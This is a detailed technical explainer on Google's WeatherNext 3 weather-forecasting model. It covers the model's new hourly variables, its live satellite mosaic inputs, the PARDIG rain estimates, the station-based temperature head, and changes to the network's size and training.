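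The second network covered 13 variables, according to Google's specifications. Seven were surface variables: temperature, sea-level pressure, sea surface temperature and two wind components each at 10 and 100 meters. The other six were temperature and geopotential at 300 and 500 hectopascals (about 9 and 5.5 kilometers up) and two wind components at 1,000 hectopascals, near sea level. WeatherNext 3 predicts the same six pressure-level variables every hour, so its hourly coverage has grown only at the surface.

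The most useful hourly addition is precipitation, which WeatherNext 2 gave only as six-hour totals. A total of 12 millimeters can mean steady light rain all afternoon or a one-hour downpour that floods a street. With an hourly forecast, a user can distinguish the two and see whether the rain is likely to stop before evening.

WeatherNext 3 calculates all six hours of a step in one network with the same noise, so it can also learn how one hour relates to the next.

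### Clouds, sunlight and dewpoint

WeatherNext 3 adds four cloud variables, which give the fraction of the sky covered by cloud in total and at low, medium and high levels. The three levels can add up to more than the total because clouds can overlap. If low and high clouds each cover half the sky, the total can be anywhere from half to all of it. The separate levels are useful for solar power because thin, high clouds usually block less sunlight than thick, low ones.

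Two of the new variables describe sunlight. One is all the solar energy that reaches a horizontal surface on the ground, including light scattered by clouds and air. The other includes only the energy that arrives in a straight line from the sun, which matters most for solar power plants that focus sunlight with mirrors. Google gives both as energy per square meter over an hour, so a value of 1.8 million joules per square meter corresponds to an average of 500 watts per square meter.

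HRES records solar energy as a running total from the start of each forecast, so before training, the developers subtracted each hour's total from the next to get hourly amounts. The total is zero at the starting time, as it is for rain, so they replaced it with a value from the previous forecast.

The network also predicts the direct sunlight that would reach the ground under a cloudless sky. These forecasts had much less skill than expected, and Rasp and colleagues write that Google does not release them. Google still lists "clear-sky solar irradiance" in its description of the 0.05° dataset, but that dataset contains only temperature and dewpoint.

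WeatherNext 3 adds cloud and sunlight forecasts, which Google presents together with 100-meter wind as a new set of variables for renewable energy. WeatherNext 2 already forecast 100-meter wind at 0.25°, so the change for wind farms is the finer grid. The network is trained to forecast cloud and sunlight using ERA5 and HRES, and may reproduce their errors, as WeatherNext 2 did with rain.

WeatherNext 2 almost certainly did not predict dewpoint or total cloud cover, although Google's guide for users who switch to the new model implies that it did. The guide includes dewpoint in a table of renamed variables, which contradicts another Google document, in which Rasp and colleagues state that WeatherNext 2 does not predict dewpoint. Neither variable appears in Google's full variable list for WeatherNext 2, in the specifications of its hourly and six-hourly versions, or in the published dataset.

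WeatherNext 2 predicted humidity only on pressure levels. The lowest of these, 1,000 hectopascals, is usually about 100 meters above sea level, so it is underground in a city as high as Madrid. WeatherNext 3 predicts dewpoint and temperature at 2 meters above the ground. Users can use these to calculate the relative humidity of the air around them, for example to judge the risk of fog or heat stress.

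## Live satellite data and hourly updates

WeatherNext 3 divides its forecasts into hourly steps and also makes a new forecast every hour. Neither feature requires the other. A model could run once a day and still give the temperature for every hour of the coming week.

WeatherNext 2 started only from HRES analyses, which arrive every six hours. Running the model more often would have given the same forecast, apart from random noise. WeatherNext 3 can usefully run every hour because it also takes in satellite images, which arrive hourly. According to Ars Technica's *Update to Google’s AI weather model improves forecast accuracy* (2026), this is the biggest change in the new version.

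Regional forecasters already had hourly updates. For example, the US agency NOAA runs a model called HRRR for the contiguous United States. Collecting new observations, merging them into a fresh analysis and calculating a forecast takes about an hour for each run, according to *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues, 2025). Google's system covers the whole globe and feeds satellite images directly into the network instead of making a fresh analysis.

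### The satellite mosaic

Each geostationary satellite can image only one side of the Earth, so Google combines images from several into a near-global mosaic. GOES-18 and GOES-19 cover the Americas and the oceans on either side, Meteosat-11 covers Europe and Africa, Meteosat-9 covers the Indian Ocean, and Himawari-8 and Himawari-9 cover East Asia and the western Pacific. Rasp and colleagues produce one mosaic an hour on the 0.1° grid, with an archive going back to 2016.

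The method comes from Global MetNet, an earlier Google model by Agrawal and colleagues that forecasts rain up to 12 hours ahead. The method first converts the data from all satellites to common units. Where two satellites cover the same place, it averages their images and gives more weight to the satellite with the more central view, which prevents visible seams. The data take about half an hour to reach Google and slightly less to process, so the newest mosaic is about an hour old.

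Because the satellites carry different cameras, Agrawal and colleagues matched the cameras' channels by wavelength and built 18 mosaics, one for each band. WeatherNext 3 uses 11 of them, from 0.64 micrometers (red light) to 13.3 micrometers (far into the infrared). Meteosat-9 and Meteosat-11, which have the oldest cameras of the group, can supply exactly these 11 bands, so none has a gap over Europe or the Indian Ocean. WeatherNext 3 leaves out the seven bands that only newer satellites measure, including an extra water-vapor channel at 6.94 micrometers.

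WeatherNext 3 also uses less detailed input than Global MetNet, which takes mosaics on a 0.05° grid at half-hour intervals. Agrawal and colleagues note that small-scale features of showers and thunderstorms can develop and disappear in under 30 minutes. Some will therefore appear and disappear between two hourly images.

### What the images show

The images record radiation, and the network has to learn about the weather from it. Three of the 11 channels, at 0.64, 0.863 and 1.61 micrometers, measure reflected sunlight. Thick clouds are bright in the first two. Ice absorbs more 1.61-micrometer light than water droplets do, so the third channel helps distinguish icy cloud tops from low clouds made of droplets.

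The other eight channels are infrared and work at night too. Clear air is nearly transparent at 11.2 micrometers, so the satellite measures the temperature of the ground or, where there is thick cloud, of the cloud top. A thunderstorm with its top at −60 degrees stands out from ground at 25 degrees. Water vapor absorbs strongly at 6.2 and 7.33 micrometers, so most of the radiation in these channels comes from moist air several kilometers up. They therefore carry information about humidity there even without clouds, and a sequence of images also contains clues to the wind at that height.

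These instruments cannot observe anything beneath thick cloud, including rain. A large thunderstorm spreads cold cloud far beyond the area where rain is falling, and an infrared image does not clearly distinguish the rainy area from the surrounding cloud. The images also do not directly measure surface pressure, and the three sunlight channels are dark at night. Microwave instruments can measure through most clouds, but they fly on lower-orbit satellites that pass over any one place only occasionally. ECMWF uses microwave data in its analysis, but Google's mosaic does not include it.

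Coverage is also poor toward the poles. Even at its own longitude, a geostationary satellite is only 22 degrees above the horizon at 60° north. An image pixel there covers about three times as much ground from north to south as one at the equator. A cloud top 10 kilometers up appears about 25 kilometers too far north in an uncorrected image, a shift of two points on the 0.1° grid. Beyond 81° the satellite is below the horizon. In Svalbard, at 78° north, the hourly images therefore add almost nothing about the local weather.

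### How a run starts

Like WeatherNext 2, WeatherNext 3 starts from two atmospheric states six hours apart, but it also uses the 12 latest satellite mosaics. Each mosaic has 11 channels, so together they supply 132 values at every point of the 0.1° grid, compared with 24 surface values from the two atmospheric states.

Rasp and colleagues give the example of a run at 14 UTC, when the newest mosaic is from 13 UTC but the newest HRES analysis is from 06 UTC. The latest six images, from 08 to 13 UTC, belong with an atmospheric state at 08 UTC, so using the 06 UTC analysis would leave a gap. The developers therefore take the 08 UTC state from the two-hour HRES forecast that started from that analysis. Rasp and colleagues name only these six images, but by the same rule, the other six cover 02 to 07 UTC and belong with the earlier atmospheric state, at 02 UTC.

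Extending the rule to the surrounding hours gives the following inputs:

| Time of run | Latest atmospheric state | Latest six mosaics |
|---|---|---|
| 12 UTC | HRES analysis for 06 UTC | 06 to 11 UTC |
| 13 UTC | 1-hour HRES forecast for 07 UTC | 07 to 12 UTC |
| 14 UTC | 2-hour HRES forecast for 08 UTC | 08 to 13 UTC |
| 15 UTC | 3-hour HRES forecast for 09 UTC | 09 to 14 UTC |
| 16 UTC | 4-hour HRES forecast for 10 UTC | 10 to 15 UTC |
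| 17 UTC | 5-hour HRES forecast for 11 UTC | 11 to 16 UTC |
| 18 UTC | HRES analysis for 12 UTC | 12 to 17 UTC |

Google names each run after the time of its atmospheric state, so the forecast it starts computing at 14 UTC is called the 08 UTC run. If computing and delivering the forecast takes an hour, users receive it at 15 UTC, when the newest satellite image it uses is two hours old.

The network's first step goes from 08 to 14 UTC. This period is already over, and the satellite images cover most of it. Suppose the HRES forecast for 08 UTC has clear skies over northern Italy, but the images from 10 UTC onward show cold cloud tops growing there. The network can then predict a thunderstorm at 14 UTC that the atmospheric state alone would not suggest. The first step therefore partly serves as data assimilation, because it corrects an earlier estimate of the atmosphere with newer observations.

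In conventional data assimilation, a forecasting center calculates what radiation a satellite should measure for a given state of the atmosphere, then adjusts the state to reduce the mismatch with the actual measurements. Clouds make that calculation difficult. WeatherNext 3 learns from past cases which patterns in satellite images precede which weather, instead of calculating radiation, and can use cloudy images as readily as clear ones.

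The network had about a decade of satellite images to learn from. For training on the years before 2016, the developers filled the image channels with average values, which contain no information about the day's clouds. They used ERA5 for the atmospheric state in those years and HRES from 2016 onward, so every training example with real images also has an HRES state, as in live use. The examples from 2016 onward also include HRES forecasts up to five hours ahead as starting states, which prepared the network for the runs between analyses.

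### Carrying the images forward

Real images are available only at the start, so the network also predicts future ones. If the predicted images keep the same timing relative to the atmospheric state, the first step in the example produces the weather up to 14 UTC and images for 14 to 19 UTC. The second step uses the real images from 08 to 13 UTC and the predicted ones from 14 to 19 UTC. From the third step onward, the network uses only predicted images.

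The predicted images let the network keep details that the other variables do not include. Cloud cover, for example, does not show how cold the cloud tops are, but a predicted infrared image can carry that information into the next step. Errors in the predicted images can also carry forward.

The network predicts temperature and wind as changes from the last input, but it predicts each satellite image from scratch. Rasp and colleagues do not explain this choice, but the previous image is often a poor guide to the next one. Clouds can cross many grid points in six hours, and the sunlight channels go dark at sunset. Google's list of published variables does not include the images.

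Agrawal and colleagues give an example of how much newer images can matter. Thunderstorms developed over West Africa on the afternoon of 24 April 2024. The HRES forecast from 06 UTC showed almost no sign of them. Global MetNet, which started just before 12 UTC with recent images, placed the storms well and got their intensity roughly right. The developers selected this case and had also trained Global MetNet on rain measurements from a radar in space, so the images may explain only part of the difference.

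### What still comes from ECMWF

Only four of the 24 daily runs, those at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC, start from an HRES analysis. The other 20 start from an HRES forecast. Google's developer pages list the inputs as satellite mosaics and "ECMWF HRES analysis", without mentioning the forecasts.

The difference is smaller than it may seem, because the 06 UTC analysis includes observations made up to 09 UTC. The two-hour forecast for 08 UTC therefore falls within the period covered by ECMWF's observations. Only the four- and five-hour forecasts extend past that period, by one and two hours. A physics-based forecast usually loses little accuracy in that time, although it can miss a new thunderstorm.

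Some hourly updates contain much more new information than others. Between the runs at 12 and 17 UTC, the only new measurements are satellite images. At 18 UTC, the next analysis adds six more hours of readings from weather stations, aircraft, balloons and dozens of other satellite instruments.

Satellite data are the only live observations that WeatherNext 3 receives. If an airport thermometer in Lyon shows at 13 UTC that the air is 3 degrees warmer than HRES predicted, the 14 UTC run does not receive that reading. The reading can affect the forecast only through a later ECMWF analysis. The developers used station readings and cyclone records to train the network, but they do not supply current ones when it runs.

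WeatherNext 3 also has no rain estimates in its input for the first step. Rasp and colleagues write that neither of the two satellite-based products they trained it on, IMERG and PARDIG, is available quickly enough. The final version of IMERG takes about three and a half months. A faster version takes five to six hours, but Agrawal and colleagues found that removing it from Global MetNet made no discernible difference, probably because the satellite images were newer. From the second step onward, WeatherNext 3 can use its own rain predictions as input.

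Other tests of Global MetNet suggest how satellite images and HRES data complement each other. Agrawal and colleagues used the critical success index, which divides the number of correct rain forecasts by the number of times that rain was forecast, observed or both. A perfect score is 1. Without satellite images, the score for rain at the current moment fell by 0.03 to 0.05, while scores for later hours changed little. Without HRES data, the score fell by about 0.08 for rain of 2.4 millimeters an hour, mainly at lead times beyond six hours. Global MetNet also received HRES's own rain forecasts, which WeatherNext 3 does not, so the second result may overstate the value of the starting state. But the pattern makes sense for both models, because a cloud image is most useful for the next few hours, while the weather two days ahead depends on winds, temperature and moisture over a much larger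 area.

Google describes the model as having "live satellite assimilation". This is accurate only if assimilation means using new images to correct a state that ECMWF has already prepared. Rasp and colleagues describe it more precisely in their conclusion as an analysis-based model that they augmented with observations. ECMWF's own operational AI model also relies on conventional analyses. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues call this a "hard dependency" on 4D-Var, the center's data assimilation method, in their slides.

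### Forecasting without an analysis

ECMWF is also testing a model that uses no analysis, either in training or to start a forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) presents a real-time prototype that builds its own internal description of the atmosphere from the latest 30 hours of observations, processed in five six-hour windows. Its inputs include microwave and infrared satellite measurements, readings from weather stations, ships, balloons and aircraft, and wind estimates based on cloud movement. Geostationary images are not among the listed inputs. The center runs one version at a resolution of about 100 kilometers and another at about 30, and considers hourly or even half-hourly updates possible in principle.

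The research version, AIFS-DOP, learned from about 40 years of observations. In *Predecir el tiempo directamente desde las observaciones*, Rivera (2026) reports that in a test on one year between 2021 and 2022, it was competitive with ECMWF's physics-based model of that time on several measures, especially in the tropics. Rivera cautions that the test does not show that it matches today's system. Without the quality control that an analysis normally provides, the live prototype turned pressure readings that were far too low, from several buoys, into small storms that did not exist. ECMWF removed the false storms by checking the readings against an earlier forecast from the same model. Google leaves that checking to ECMWF for everything except the satellite images.

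### How far each run reaches

The 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC runs extend to 15 days, and the other 20 daily runs stop after 48 hours. Google counts the 48 hours from the time of the atmospheric state. The 08 UTC run, for example, reaches users at about 15 UTC and ends at 08 UTC two days later, which leaves them about 41 hours of forecast.

Google does not give a reason for the 48-hour limit, but shorter runs need much less computation. A 48-hour forecast takes eight steps instead of 60, so each ensemble member needs 400 steps a day, compared with 1,440 if every run were full length. The limit probably sacrifices little skill, since new images help most in the first hours. In Google's tests on rain, hourly runs gained two to three hours of lead time.

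The short runs include the surface weather on the 0.1° grid and the finer temperature and dewpoint forecasts, but not the fields on pressure levels, so an airline that wants winds at cruising altitude gets new values only four times a day.

The same applies to anyone planning more than two days ahead. Just before 19 UTC on a Tuesday, the newest forecast for Saturday still comes from the 06 UTC run, whose latest satellite image is from 11 UTC.

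## Learning from rain estimates and weather stations

Live satellite images gave WeatherNext 3 newer information to start from. Google also changed what the network learns to predict. WeatherNext 2 learned everything except cyclones from analyses, so it also learned their errors. WeatherNext 3 still learns from analyses, but also from two satellite-based estimates of rain and from temperature and humidity readings taken at weather stations, on ships and on buoys.

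### Three forecasts of the same rain

WeatherNext 3 makes three forecasts of each hour's precipitation on the 0.1° grid. It learned the first from the rain in ERA5 and HRES, the second from NASA's global estimate, IMERG, and the third from Google's own estimate, PARDIG. Google's list of variables labels the first "model native" and the third "experimental". All three come from the same calculation with the same random noise, but they can give different amounts for the same town because their training data differ.

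Rasp and colleagues gave the new sources much more weight in the training loss, with 0.75 for PARDIG and 0.543 for IMERG, compared with 0.05 for each rain total from the analysis.

IMERG combines data from many satellites, relying mainly on microwave instruments that pass over any given place only occasionally. NASA fills the gaps between passes by moving the rain along and blending in estimates from geostationary infrared images. It estimates the motion by matching successive hourly maps of water vapor, liquid water and precipitation from its own weather models. Filling the gaps this way can smooth out small features. For the Final version, which WeatherNext 3 learned from, NASA also adjusts the monthly totals over land using rain gauges.

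According to the Climate Data Guide's *IMERG precipitation algorithm and the Global Precipitation Measurement (GPM) Mission*, IMERG is less accurate than local radar or gauges. In cold seasons it is no better than numerical models and sometimes worse, especially over snow and ice and near mountains. IMERG may therefore be no more accurate than the analysis during a Norwegian winter.

The Final version of IMERG currently ends in September 2025 because NASA is preparing a new release. Google trained the live WeatherNext 3 on data up to the end of June 2026, so the last nine months of the training data had no IMERG values.

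### How Google built PARDIG

The most direct measurements of rain from space come from radar, which can measure rain beneath thick cloud. The main satellite of the Global Precipitation Measurement (GPM) mission carries a radar that measures patches about 5 kilometers across, in a strip 245 kilometers wide, as far as about 67° north and south. It supplies around 250,000 measurements an hour but returns to a given place only every few days, so nearly all of the globe has no radar measurement in any given hour.

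PARDIG (Precipitation AI Reanalysis: Densely Inferred GPM) fills in the rest with a neural network. Rasp and colleagues described it briefly in September 2026, and Shalev, Rasp and colleagues explained the method in a separate paper, *PARDIG*, that November. They note that WeatherNext 3 learned from a slightly earlier internal version with a very similar design.

To estimate the rain at 12 UTC, the network takes ECMWF's atmospheric states for 10, 11, 12 and 13 UTC and eight satellite mosaics, one every half hour from 10:00 to 13:30. It resembles one step of WeatherNext 3, but is smaller and has no random noise. In training, it predicts the rain rate at the exact place and time of each GPM measurement between 11 and 13 UTC. Once trained, it can also estimate the rain rate where the radar did not pass, because the images and atmospheric states cover those places too. The developers run it for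 every point of the 0.1° grid at 15-minute intervals and combine the results into hourly totals.

This task is easier than forecasting because the network has images from both before and after the moment in question. The network learned from satellite radar how to recognize rain in the other data, and it infers most of PARDIG's values from cloud images and ECMWF's model. Google's description of PARDIG as a reanalysis "based on satellite radar" could therefore mislead.

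The inputs differ between versions. Rasp and colleagues list microwave soundings, which carry information about moisture and ice inside clouds, among the inputs of the version they used. Google has since published a version that starts in 2016 and uses no microwave soundings, and another that covers 1999 to 2023 and uses them along with ERA5 and coarser satellite images taken every three hours. The network for the 1999 to 2023 version was trained only on GPM measurements made since March 2014, so for earlier years it applies what it learned from that later period to older satellite data.

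Shalev and colleagues left IMERG out of the inputs because the network relied too heavily on it in early experiments, matching the GPM data better but doing worse against independent measurements. IMERG uses a microwave instrument on the main GPM satellite, so it is most accurate where that satellite passes overhead. Those are also the only places where PARDIG has measurements to learn from.

The network outputs a probability for each of 14 ranges of rain rate. Taking the median would give too little rain, because the chance of rain at a given point and moment is often below 50% even when some is likely nearby. The developers therefore use cutoffs below 50%, chosen so that moderate and heavy rates occur about as often as in the GPM data. Suppose the network gives a 40% chance of at least 1 millimeter an hour, a 30% chance of at least 1.6, and much smaller chances of heavier rain. The median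 is below 1 millimeter an hour. The cutoff for both rates is 32%, which is 8 points below the first probability and 2 points above the second. PARDIG's estimate is therefore four-fifths of the way from 1 to 1.6, or about 1.5 millimeters an hour.

WeatherNext 3 learns from these single values, and its training does not distinguish a confident estimate from a doubtful one.

### How good the rain estimates are

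PARDIG's developers built it without ground radar or rain gauges, so they could test it against both. The table shows results from Shalev and colleagues for the version that starts in 2016. The scores are the critical success index for hourly rain, where 1 is perfect. The second column gives the share of the Earth's surface, excluding the areas nearest the poles, that gets at least 0.1 millimeters of rain in an average hour.

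| Rain record | Area with rain | US radar, 1 mm | US radar, 15 mm | Gauges worldwide, 1 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 18.2% | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| HRES, first six hours | 16.9% | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| IMERG Final | 10.2% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| PARDIG | 7.4% | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

ERA5 has rain over more than twice as much of the globe as PARDIG, and most of that rain is very light. The true area is probably between the two, because the GPM radar misses some drizzle and light snow. ERA5 also almost never has a heavy downpour in the right place at the right hour. A network trained on ERA5 learns to forecast widespread drizzle, which helps explain why WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts improved most around the boundary between rain and no rain.

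The closest competitor, MSWEP, a record that combines satellites, ERA5 and gauges, scored 0.43 against US radar at 1 millimeter. The test years, 2016 to 2023, overlap with PARDIG's training period, but PARDIG's scores against radar in the United States and Japan did not fall in 2024 and 2025, which the network had not trained on. Google ran the tests itself, but anyone can repeat them because the estimates are public.

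PARDIG scored better than IMERG at 90% of 36,678 rain gauges, and at 97% of those within 30 degrees of the equator. Random errors in ERA5, the old training data, are largest in the tropics, so the new training data should help most there. IMERG scored better at 5% of the gauges, mainly in high mountains such as parts of the Rockies and the Alps.

PARDIG also gives too little winter precipitation in the Alps relative to summer. Poleward of about 50°, it has less rain and snow than any other record in the comparison, and beyond 67° the network had no radar measurements to learn from. Shalev and colleagues suspect the radar's difficulty with snow contributes to the shortfall. The forecast trained on PARDIG may not be the best of the three for snowfall in Norway or Alaska.

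In the published version that reaches back to 1999, the early years also show less rain, probably because there were fewer satellites. Average rain between 60° south and 60° north is 13% lower in 2001–2005 than in 2016–2023. If the internal version had the same fault, WeatherNext 3 learned from rain estimates that were too low in those years. The later stages of its training use only data from 2016 onward, which should limit the effect.

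Google now publishes PARDIG estimates two to eight hours after the moment they describe, so a later model might be able to use them as input from the start of a forecast.

### From the grid to a thermometer

PARDIG borrowed its output head from WeatherNext 3, which uses the same design to forecast temperature and dewpoint at weather stations. Stations are scattered irregularly, and a grid cell may contain three of them or none. Instead of forcing their readings onto a grid, the station head calculates a forecast for the exact place of each reading:

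1. At each point of the 0.1° grid, the network has 1,024 numbers from before the processor mesh and another 1,024 from after it. A small network combines both sets with those of neighboring points.
2. The head interpolates the result to the requested place. It takes a weighted average of the four surrounding grid points, in which nearer points count more.
3. A second small network takes the elevation of the place, a flag for land or sea, and the time within the six-hour step. The time runs from −1 at the start of the step to 0 at the end, so 15 UTC in a step from 12 to 18 UTC is −0.5.
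4. A third network takes the results of the second and third steps and calculates temperature and dewpoint.

Suppose a village at 600 meters and a ridge at 1,600 meters are 5 kilometers apart in the same 10-kilometer grid cell. The cell has an average elevation of 1,100 meters and a forecast temperature of 2°C. The standard elevation correction of 6.5°C per kilometer gives 5.25°C in the village and −1.25°C on the ridge. These temperatures are plausible on a windy afternoon. But on a clear, calm winter night, cold air drains into the valley, and the village may be at −4°C while the ridge is at 1°C. The correction raises the village's forecast temperature when it should lower it.

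The station head receives similar interpolated numbers for both places, and the main difference is the elevation. The interpolated numbers can also contain information about wind, cloud and the surrounding terrain. The head can learn from stations in other valleys that low ground is often warmer than the ridges in windy weather and colder on calm, clear nights, while a fixed rate of temperature change per kilometer of elevation can't represent both patterns.

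The head receives no information about which way a slope faces or whether a place is in a city or a forest. So two farms at 900 meters on opposite sides of a ridge get almost the same forecast, even if one is in the sun all afternoon and the other is in shade.

Google makes the 0.05° map by running the head at every point of a regular grid, for every hour and ensemble member. The results cover the whole globe, including places far from any station, although Google describes them as temperature and dewpoint "at station locations". A denser map would show more of the terrain but add no information about the weather, because all the points draw on the same 0.1° grid.

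In training, the head uses each station's exact elevation, but for the published map it uses the average elevation around each point. In the example, those averages might be 800 meters for the village and 1,400 for the ridge, so the map would show a smaller contrast than direct calculations for 600 and 1,600 meters. Rasp and colleagues found that calculating forecasts for exact station locations made only a marginal difference to their scores. But many of the stations they tested were at airports, which are usually on flat ground, so the difference may be larger in steep terrain.

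### Where the readings come from

Rasp and colleagues combined three collections of readings. The first comes from about 5,000 airport weather stations. The second comes from dense regional networks, mainly in Europe and North America, which had about 15,000 stations in 2024. The third comes from ships and buoys, which supplied about 3,000 readings an hour that year. The developers kept a random 5% of the land stations out of training for testing. They trained the head only on temperature and dewpoint, so the wind forecasts still depend on analyses.

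The paper is inconsistent about which readings the head learned from. The text gives June 2001 as the start of the data, but the overview of training data gives 2016. For the finished head, 2016 is more plausible, because the head works from the 0.1° grid, for which training data begin that year. The list of training stages also mentions only the airport stations. If that list is complete, the head learned from far fewer stations than the description suggests.

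Google says in its announcement that the 5-kilometer forecasts are particularly vital for Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, which have had few high-resolution forecasts. Much of this area also has few weather stations, so the random 5% sample of stations used for testing has the same gaps. The test results therefore mainly reflect performance in places like Europe and North America.

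During development, the head had strong biases where readings were sparse, such as the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans. An airport network has few stations on plateaus at 4,500 meters, so the head had to extrapolate from lower elevations. To reduce the biases, the developers added 2,000 artificial stations an hour at random locations and filled them with values interpolated from ERA5 or HRES. According to Rasp and colleagues, this greatly reduced the biases without making forecasts worse at the stations kept out of training.

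If the locations are spread evenly over the globe, about 600 of the 2,000 are on land. But the locations change every hour, so over several years they cover even remote mountains, where the head learns mostly to reproduce the analysis. This prevents large errors, but the 0.05° map of the high Andes therefore contains much less information from thermometers than the map of the Alps.

The artificial readings could also weaken what the head learns about elevation. They are interpolated from an analysis that uses smoothed terrain, and Rasp and colleagues do not mention correcting them for the true elevation of the chosen point. Without a correction, a peak at 5,500 meters in a cell with an average elevation of 4,500 meters would get a temperature about 6.5°C too high.

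### The 5-degree filter

Some thermometers are broken, and some ships report the wrong position. The developers removed land readings that the data providers had marked as bad and discarded ship and buoy readings outside broad physical limits. They then removed every training reading that differed from ERA5 by more than 5 degrees.

This last filter probably also removes many correct readings. On the winter night in the example, the village is at −4 degrees. If ERA5 has 2 degrees there, the filter discards the reading because the difference is 6 degrees, even though the head could learn about cold valleys from such readings.

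Elevation alone can cause such a difference. If temperature falls by 6.5 degrees per kilometer of elevation, a station 770 meters above or below the average elevation of its ERA5 grid cell will differ from ERA5 by 5 degrees even if ERA5 is perfect. Rasp and colleagues do not mention adjusting for elevation before the comparison. If they didn't, the filter would remove many readings from summits and deep valleys in ordinary weather.

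In dry air, a small difference in humidity changes the dewpoint a lot. At 30 degrees, relative humidities of 10% and 15% correspond to dewpoints more than 5 degrees apart. A modest error in ERA5's humidity over a desert could therefore also exclude an accurate dewpoint reading.

The developers trained the head on station observations to correct errors in the analysis, but the filter removes the cases where the analysis may be most wrong. The head may therefore underestimate how far local temperatures can depart from the regional average, and its ensemble may give too low a chance of a hard frost in a valley.

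The test results are somewhat reassuring because the developers removed only readings that the providers had marked as bad, and the head was still clearly more accurate on average than the other forecasts. But an average over all stations and hours can hide poor forecasts of rare local extremes. A separate score for the readings that the filter would have removed would show whether this happened, but the paper does not give one.

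### Correcting forecasts in a separate step

Rasp and colleagues cite work on statistical post-processing, the usual way of correcting forecasts to station readings, from as early as 1972. In a simple version, a forecaster fits a line for each station,

$$T_{\text{corrected}} = a + b\,T_{\text{forecast}},$$

and chooses $a$ and $b$ so that past forecasts match past readings as closely as possible. If a model is always 2 degrees too warm at an airport, setting $a$ to −2 and $b$ to 1 removes the error. Later methods also correct the spread of an ensemble, and some choose their corrections by minimizing the CRPS, the score on which Google trains WeatherNext 3.

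According to Rasp and colleagues, the station head saves time because it needs no separate correction after the forecast. It can also use the network's internal numbers, which contain more information than the published temperature, and it works at places without a station. Some post-processing methods do too, but they require a separate model.

In effect, the head is a post-processing method built into the model. The developers trained it while keeping the rest of the network fixed, and the head's forecasts do not feed into the next six-hour step. Station readings therefore improve only the head's own temperature and dewpoint forecasts, not the model's forecasts of wind, pressure or rain, or its separate temperature forecast on the 0.1° grid.

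A correction fitted to one station can still have an advantage at that station. If a thermometer beside a runway reads 1 degree warmer than the surrounding fields, a local correction can include that degree. The station head uses the same rules everywhere, so it can account for the runway only if its other inputs happen to identify the place.

Users may still need to correct forecasts of other variables. Google's *Benefits and limitations* says that station training only partly solves the problem of biased analyses, and that users who need close agreement with surface measurements may have to correct the forecasts themselves. A wind farm, for example, can do this by comparing past forecasts with its own wind measurements.

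Rasp and colleagues compared the station head with forecasts that had, at most, a simple elevation correction for temperature. They did not test it against WeatherNext 2 or ENS with a full statistical correction, so it is unclear how much of its lead would remain at a station with a long record. The head's advantage over a station-by-station correction is clearest at places with no past readings for fitting that correction.

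## Changes to the network and its training

WeatherNext 3 has to learn much more than WeatherNext 2, including hourly surface weather, satellite images and two more rain estimates. Google kept the FGN design, in which random noise inside the network produces the ensemble, but made each network larger and trained it on a longer record. It also halved the number of separately trained networks.

| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherNext 3 |
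|---|---|---|
| Width (numbers at each mesh point) | 768 | 1,024 |
| Depth (layers in the processor) | 24 | 32 |
| Separately trained networks | 4 | 2 |
| First year of ERA5 training data | 1979 | 1959 |
| Interval between starting times in ERA5 | 6 hours | 1 hour |

### A larger network

A network's parameters are the weights that it learns in training. Most of them belong to the processor's layers, where tables of weights turn one set of 768 or 1,024 numbers into another. The size of such a table grows with the square of the width, and every layer has its own tables. The number of parameters should therefore grow by a factor of about

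$$\left(\frac{1024}{768}\right)^{2}\times\frac{32}{24}\approx 2.4 .$$

Alet and colleagues put WeatherNext 2 at about 180 million parameters per network, which implies about 430 million for WeatherNext 3. Rasp and colleagues do not publish a count for WeatherNext 3, but the rule works well for the change from GenCast to WeatherNext 2. GenCast has a width of 512, 16 layers and about 57 million parameters, so the rule predicts 192 million for WeatherNext 2, which is 7% above the reported count.

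Halving the number of networks offsets most of the growth in network size. WeatherNext 3 has about 860 million parameters across its two networks, roughly a fifth more than the total of about 720 million across WeatherNext 2's four.

A larger network can memorize more of its training data and so overfit, forecasting past years better than new weather. More data helps prevent this. WeatherNext 2 trained on ERA5 states at six-hour intervals from 1979 to early 2018, which gave about 57,000 starting times. WeatherNext 3's training examples can start at any hour from 1959 to 2015 in ERA5 and from 2016 onward in HRES data, which gives about 560,000 starting times up to the end of 2022.

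Both models process 32 million examples in the first and longest part of their training. On average, WeatherNext 2 therefore trained on each starting time more than 500 times, and WeatherNext 3 fewer than 60 times. But the new data add less variety than data from unrelated times would, because the weather at 13 UTC closely resembles that at 12 UTC. The 20 extra years add weather that WeatherNext 2 was not trained on, although ERA5 is less accurate for that period because there were few satellite observations.

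### Epistemic dropout

WeatherNext 2 used its four networks to represent epistemic uncertainty, which here means uncertainty about the network itself. Two networks represent this uncertainty less well. If separately trained networks differ at random, an ensemble split equally among four contains, on average, three-quarters of the variance between all such networks, while one split equally between two contains half.

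To make up for this, Google added a technique called epistemic dropout. Ordinary dropout switches off a random selection of a network's internal numbers by setting them to zero. The selection is called a mask, and every mask leaves a slightly different, smaller network. Even 20 switches allow more than a million masks. The new version works as follows:

1. For each forecast step in training, the developers draw one mask.
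2. The network makes its two sample forecasts with that same mask, but with different noise.
3. The training loss compares both forecasts with the true weather, and the developers' software adjusts the weights.
4. In live use, every ensemble member gets its own mask, and a new one at every six-hour step, in addition to its own noise.

The mask is shared in training because a network's errors are usually smaller on its training years than on new weather. Suppose the typical error in a temperature forecast is 1 degree on the training years and 1.1 degrees on new weather. Training with this loss gives the ensemble members a spread of 1 degree, so the ensemble is overconfident in live use. The variances of independent sources add up, so the missing variance is 1.1² − 1², or 0.21, and extra independent variation with a standard deviation of about 0.46 degrees would correct the spread.

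Different masks can supply this extra variation in live use only if the two training forecasts share a mask. If the training masks differed, the loss would include the resulting difference in the spread, and the network would learn to respond less to the noise until the total was 1 degree again. With a shared mask, the noise alone has to produce the full 1 degree in training, and the separate masks add to it in live use.

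However, the loss never compares forecasts made with different masks, so training cannot tune how much variation the masks add. That amount depends largely on the proportion of the network that the developers choose to switch off, which Rasp and colleagues do not report. They write that the technique was important for preserving spread with fewer, larger networks, but they publish no scores comparing forecasts with and without it.

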